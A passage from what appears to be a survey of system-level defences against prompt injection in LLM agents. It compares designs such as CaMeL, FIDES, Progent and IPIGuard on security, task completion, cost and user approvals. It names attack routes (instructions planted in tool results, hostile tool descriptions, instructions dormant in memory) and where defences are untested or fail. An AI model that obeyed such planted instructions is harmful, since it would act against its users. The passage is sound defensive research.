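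The larger problem in comparing the two splits is that InjecAgent and AgentDojo both plant instructions in tool results, the threat that vertical separation handles best. Neither benchmark tests hostile tool descriptions or instructions that stay inactive in memory until a later session, and horizontal designs would have the most to gain from such tests. The benchmarks also don't include a person who has to approve requests, and testing with real users would be the greatest risk to horizontal designs' results.

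A policy's effect also depends on the agent's tools. *INFUSE* tested two system-level defences on command-line agents. One was modelled on CaMeL, and the other was Progent, which checks each tool call against a least-privilege policy. Neither measurably improved security. With Progent, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded more often (27.1%, up from 6.5%), and three of the four models with utility measurements lost 64% to 75% of their utility. These results apply only to the versions adapted for this test. A likely reason for the results is that a command line is one tool that can do almost anything, so rules about which tools may run restrict very little.

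### What the designs cost

Vertical designs tend to complete fewer tasks than undefended agents. CaMeL halved the number completed in Hu and colleagues' test, and FIDES completed 52.5% of banking tasks under its policies, compared with 98.8% for an ordinary agent without them. The exceptions, Twin Agent and IPIGuard, let untrusted text influence the agent that acts. Twin Agent fixed as many bugs as an undefended agent, and IPIGuard lost one percentage point. AirGapAgent, which withholds data rather than tools, lost between one and ten points. IsolateGPT had no measurable loss on its small set of harmless requests.

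Nearly every design takes longer or costs more to run. IPIGuard roughly doubled the time per task, as did IsolateGPT when applications had to work together, and Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) added 63%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. Almost all of the added time and tokens comes from extra model calls. In Hagverdiyev's test, a request took about 2 milliseconds with or without limits on the access token, and 14 to 24 milliseconds when a separate program decided whether to allow it. A designer who wants a faster system should therefore reduce model calls before removing checks.

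Other designs shift the burden to the user. In IsolateGPT, sending one report from the drive can take five approvals. PFI raised about 1.5 alerts per task. FIDES needed 36.8 approvals with o4-mini across all of AgentDojo, while its successor, Prudentia, needed 19.2. Twin Agent never prompts the user, but it also offers no guarantee.

Someone also has to write CaMeL's policies, FIDES's labels and ACE's clearances. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why this kind of work is never finished. Suppose a user tells an agent to post a comment on issue 745, a bug report, saying that the work is done. The right policy lets the agent only open the issue's page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the policy has to change, but the agent's context now contains text from the page. Clearing the context before working out the new policy is safe, but the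 agent then forgets what it was doing.

These figures don't support a ranking, because the studies used different models and measured success differently. IsolateGPT used an early version of GPT-4, and Twin Agent used GPT-5.2. PFI counted every alert as a stopped attack, DRIFT counted every question to the user as a refusal, and ACE checked whether the right application ran, not whether the answer was correct.

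Estimates of how much a single system reduces task completion can vary widely. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports that CaMeL solves 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite a published CaMeL result of 53.6% for GPT-4o, while their own undefended agent reached 83.0%. Hu and colleagues, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and fewer attempts per program, measured 30.9% with CaMeL and 61.9% without it. The apparent loss is therefore 7, 29 or 31 percentage points, depending on the model and the set-up. This spread is wider than many of the differences between systems that a ranking would rely on.
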